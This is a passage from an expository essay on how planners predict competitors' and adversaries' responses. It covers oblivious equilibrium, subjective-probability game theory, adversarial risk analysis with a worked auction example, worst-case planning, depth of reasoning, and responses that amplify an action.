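V is the expected value of the firm's future profits under the oblivious strategy, and V* is the value under the best strategy that depends on s. In both cases the competitors remain oblivious. The average is over the states the industry visits, so a poor decision in a very rare state has little effect on it.

Having many firms isn't enough to make this error vanish. A software company that ignored Microsoft would do badly even if the industry contained thousands of other firms. Weintraub and colleagues therefore add a "light-tail" condition. Let g(x) be the largest proportional change in any firm's profit that a small change in the share of firms at level x could cause. For any ε above zero, however small, there must be some level z such that

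E[g(x) if x > z, and 0 otherwise] ≤ ε

for markets of every size, where x is now the level of a randomly chosen firm. Firms large enough to matter individually must be so rare that their expected influence is negligible, and this must remain true as the market grows. Under this and some technical conditions, the error goes to zero. In the paper's worked example, which uses a standard model of consumer choice, it is enough that the average size of firms stays bounded.

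That result is about a limit, and real industries vary widely. In related work, the same researchers found one example where the approximation was good even though four firms had nearly the whole market, and another where it was poor until there were more than a thousand firms. The number of competitors is therefore at best a rough guide to how good the approximation is.

Oblivious equilibrium also misses tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. That expectation affects behaviour even if nobody ever cuts prices, but an oblivious firm doesn't have it. Weintraub and colleagues were working on a version in which every firm watches a few dominant ones and ignores the rest.

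They also suggest that firms may be better off ignoring their competitors when watching them costs more than it gains. This may excuse some of the managers who never mentioned competitors' reactions, but hardly the executives in Markstrat, where a handful of firms shared each market.

### Records and incentives

A planner who can't ignore a response needs some way to predict it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that a player should treat the other's choice like any other uncertain event. The player assigns a probability to each of the other's possible choices and takes the action with the highest average payoff. Levi (1998) writes in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that they considered whether the others are rational to be a question of fact, like what the others want. Players might then choose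 rationally, given their beliefs, and still not reach a Nash equilibrium.

The coffee seller could use this approach. If its rival responds to the price cut with probability p, the average gain is 312.5 − 586p, so the cut is profitable when p is below about 53 per cent. If rivals have responded to 30 per cent of past price cuts, the seller would expect to gain about 137.

John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach throws away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, explain that Harsanyi wanted game theory to determine how to choose the probabilities rationally.

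Harsanyi's objection is persuasive in the coffee market, where the rival has a strong incentive to reply because doing so raises its profit from 1,875 to 2,363. If most of the past price cuts were too small to be worth answering, the figure of 30 per cent is weak evidence about this one. But Kadane and Larkey could agree, because their approach lets a player use any evidence, including the rival's incentives. In practice, the two sides differ mainly over how much weight to give incentives when past behaviour suggests a different response.

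The inflation policy case supports Harsanyi. Friedman and Phelps predicted from people's incentives that the Phillips curve would shift, before American data showed much evidence of it. A forecaster who relied on the record of the early 1960s would have missed the shift. The guessing game supports Kadane and Larkey, since a player who knew how people had guessed before would have chosen about 25 and beaten anyone who assumed everyone was rational.

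Rationality may also leave the question open. Larrouy and Lecouteux give this stag hunt, with the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First player chooses B | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. The first player should choose A if the second is more than 50 per cent likely to choose A, but rationality alone doesn't determine how likely that is. Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that people estimate this probability by imagining themselves in the other's place. They acknowledge that the method misleads people when the other player reasons differently from them.

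Such a probability is also difficult to measure. The standard method is to see which bets a person would accept on the event. But as *Assessing Strategic Risk* points out, offering a bet on an adversary's choice changes the players' incentives. A defender who will be paid if the second target is attacked has less reason to guard it.

### Solving the opponent's problem

Adversarial risk analysis uses both incentives and personal probabilities. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks developed it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) for problems such as counterterrorism and competition between companies. The planner works out what the opponent would do for each set of aims and beliefs the opponent might have, and weights the answers by how likely each set seems. A computer can draw thousands of possible opponents at random, find each one's best choice and count how often each choice comes up.

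Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, illustrate the method with a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Daphne thinks that her rival, Apollo, is modelling her as someone who bids a random fraction of what the book is worth to her. In their calculation, Apollo puts his chance of winning with a bid of a dollars at (a/200)⁹. If the book is worth v to him, he maximizes

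(v − a) · (a/200)⁹

which leads him to bid 90 per cent of v. Daphne doesn't know v, but thinks it is between $140 and $200 and most likely around $170. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely around $153. The book is worth $175 to her, so she chooses the bid x that maximizes (175 − x) times her chance of winning.

The paper gives her best bid as $161.67, but its own numbers describe a triangular distribution, for which the best bid is about $156.20. That bid would win 61 per cent of the time and earn her $11.50 on average, compared with $10.26 for the paper's bid. The result also depends on how Apollo reasons. If he bids 95 per cent of his value, her chance of winning with $156.20 falls to 33 per cent.

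Harsanyi represented uncertainty about an opponent by giving each player a "type" that determines what the player wants and believes. Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defender's move before choosing, Harsanyi's method and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence, given the same probabilities. ARMOR, the scheduling program at Los Angeles airport, used this kind of model. The two methods can recommend different defences when both sides choose at once, because Harsanyi's assumes the players share knowledge of the probabilities.

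### Planning for the worst

Worst-case planning avoids the dispute by choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. It requires a list of what the responder can do, but no model of what the responder wants.

The two-target example, where the defender can lose 5 at the first target or 3 at the second, shows how much the defender gives up for this protection. Suppose one possible attacker values the targets as the defender does, while another wants only publicity and values both at 5. The defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of facing the publicity-seeker.

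| Probability of guarding the first target | Average loss to the publicity-seeker | Average loss to the other attacker | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 2.45 | 1.71 |
| 0.625 (worst-case plan) | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |

At 0.51 the publicity-seeker attacks the less valuable target, because it is guarded slightly less often. The average loss falls to 1.71, about 9 per cent below the worst-case plan's. The gain depends on the defender's estimate, and the worst-case plan is better if the publicity-seeker is less than 62.5 per cent likely. Attacks on airports are so rare that a defender would struggle to justify an estimate of 80 per cent over one of 60, so planning for the worst is sensible here. Departing from an unexploitable strategy is much easier to justify for a poker program that has data on thousands of an opponent's hands.

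Planning for the worst case can work poorly when the players' interests partly coincide. In the stag hunt, a player who plans this way always chooses B for its guaranteed payoff of 1, no matter how likely the other player is to choose A.

A compromise is to plan for the worst opponent within a limited range. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* proposes this for attackers who reason for only a few steps, as in level-k models.

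### Crediting others with too much foresight

*Adversarial Risk Analysis*, an article in *Chance*, a magazine for statisticians, describes two opposite errors. Classical risk analysis treats an opponent as a force of nature with no agenda, while classical game theory assumes the opponent can calculate almost without limit. Most of the failures in the earlier cases were of the first kind. But people in Goodie, Doshi and Young's experiment made worse choices because they expected short-sighted opponents to look ahead, and second-order LOLA did worse than LOLA for the same reason.

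Too much caution can be expensive. Banks and colleagues object that game theory tends to assume the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads planners to buy costly protection against attackers who may be less ruthless and less calculating than assumed.

Which error is worse depends on the payoffs. In the game modelled on Hedden and Zhang's experiment, the first player can stop and get 3, or move on and get 4 if the second player is short-sighted and 1 if the second player looks ahead. A first player who wrongly assumes foresight stops and gets 1 less than they could have, while one who wrongly assumes short-sightedness moves on and gets 2 less. The first player should therefore move on only if the probability that the second player is short-sighted is greater than two thirds.

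A planner who does expect foresight from others has to decide how much to expect. If both sides choose at once, an attacker's choice depends on what he thinks the defender will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. Each level requires more guesses about the other's aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues recommend stopping when the planner has no more information and treating the remaining possibilities as equally likely. They add that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

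Stopping the reasoning early does little harm if each further step changes the answer less than the one before. In the coffee market, the starting price of 50 is 16.7 above the equilibrium. The gap is 4.2 after one step, 1.0 after two and 0.3 after three. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, each further step changes the answer completely, so a player who can't tell how far the opponent reasons does better by randomizing.

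If an attacker can see the defender's move, this regress largely disappears, because he doesn't have to guess what she will do. Publishing a rule or committing to a plan can therefore make responders easier to predict, as well as change what they do.

### Responses that build on an action

A planner who has learned to expect resistance may overlook responses that help. Suppose both players in the stag hunt are choosing B and getting 1 each. If the second player's choice were fixed, switching to A would leave the first player with nothing. But if the second player sees the switch before choosing, their best response is also A, and both get 3.

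The responder also gains in this case, but a response can help the planner even when the responder doesn't gain. In the output market, the follower's cut in production helped the leader, while the follower's own profit fell sharply.

Responses can also build on an action in a way that harms the planner. In the lending example, each rise in predicted defaults caused more defaults. If each round adds k times as much as the one before, and k is below 1, the total change is

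1 / (1 − k)

times the initial change. In that example k was 0.8, so an underlying default rate of 5 per cent became 25. A planner who counted only the first round of responses would have predicted 9. With k at 1 or more, the changes never die out. The two programs pricing the biology book on Amazon were in that range, and looking one round ahead would have shown an increase of only a little over a quarter.
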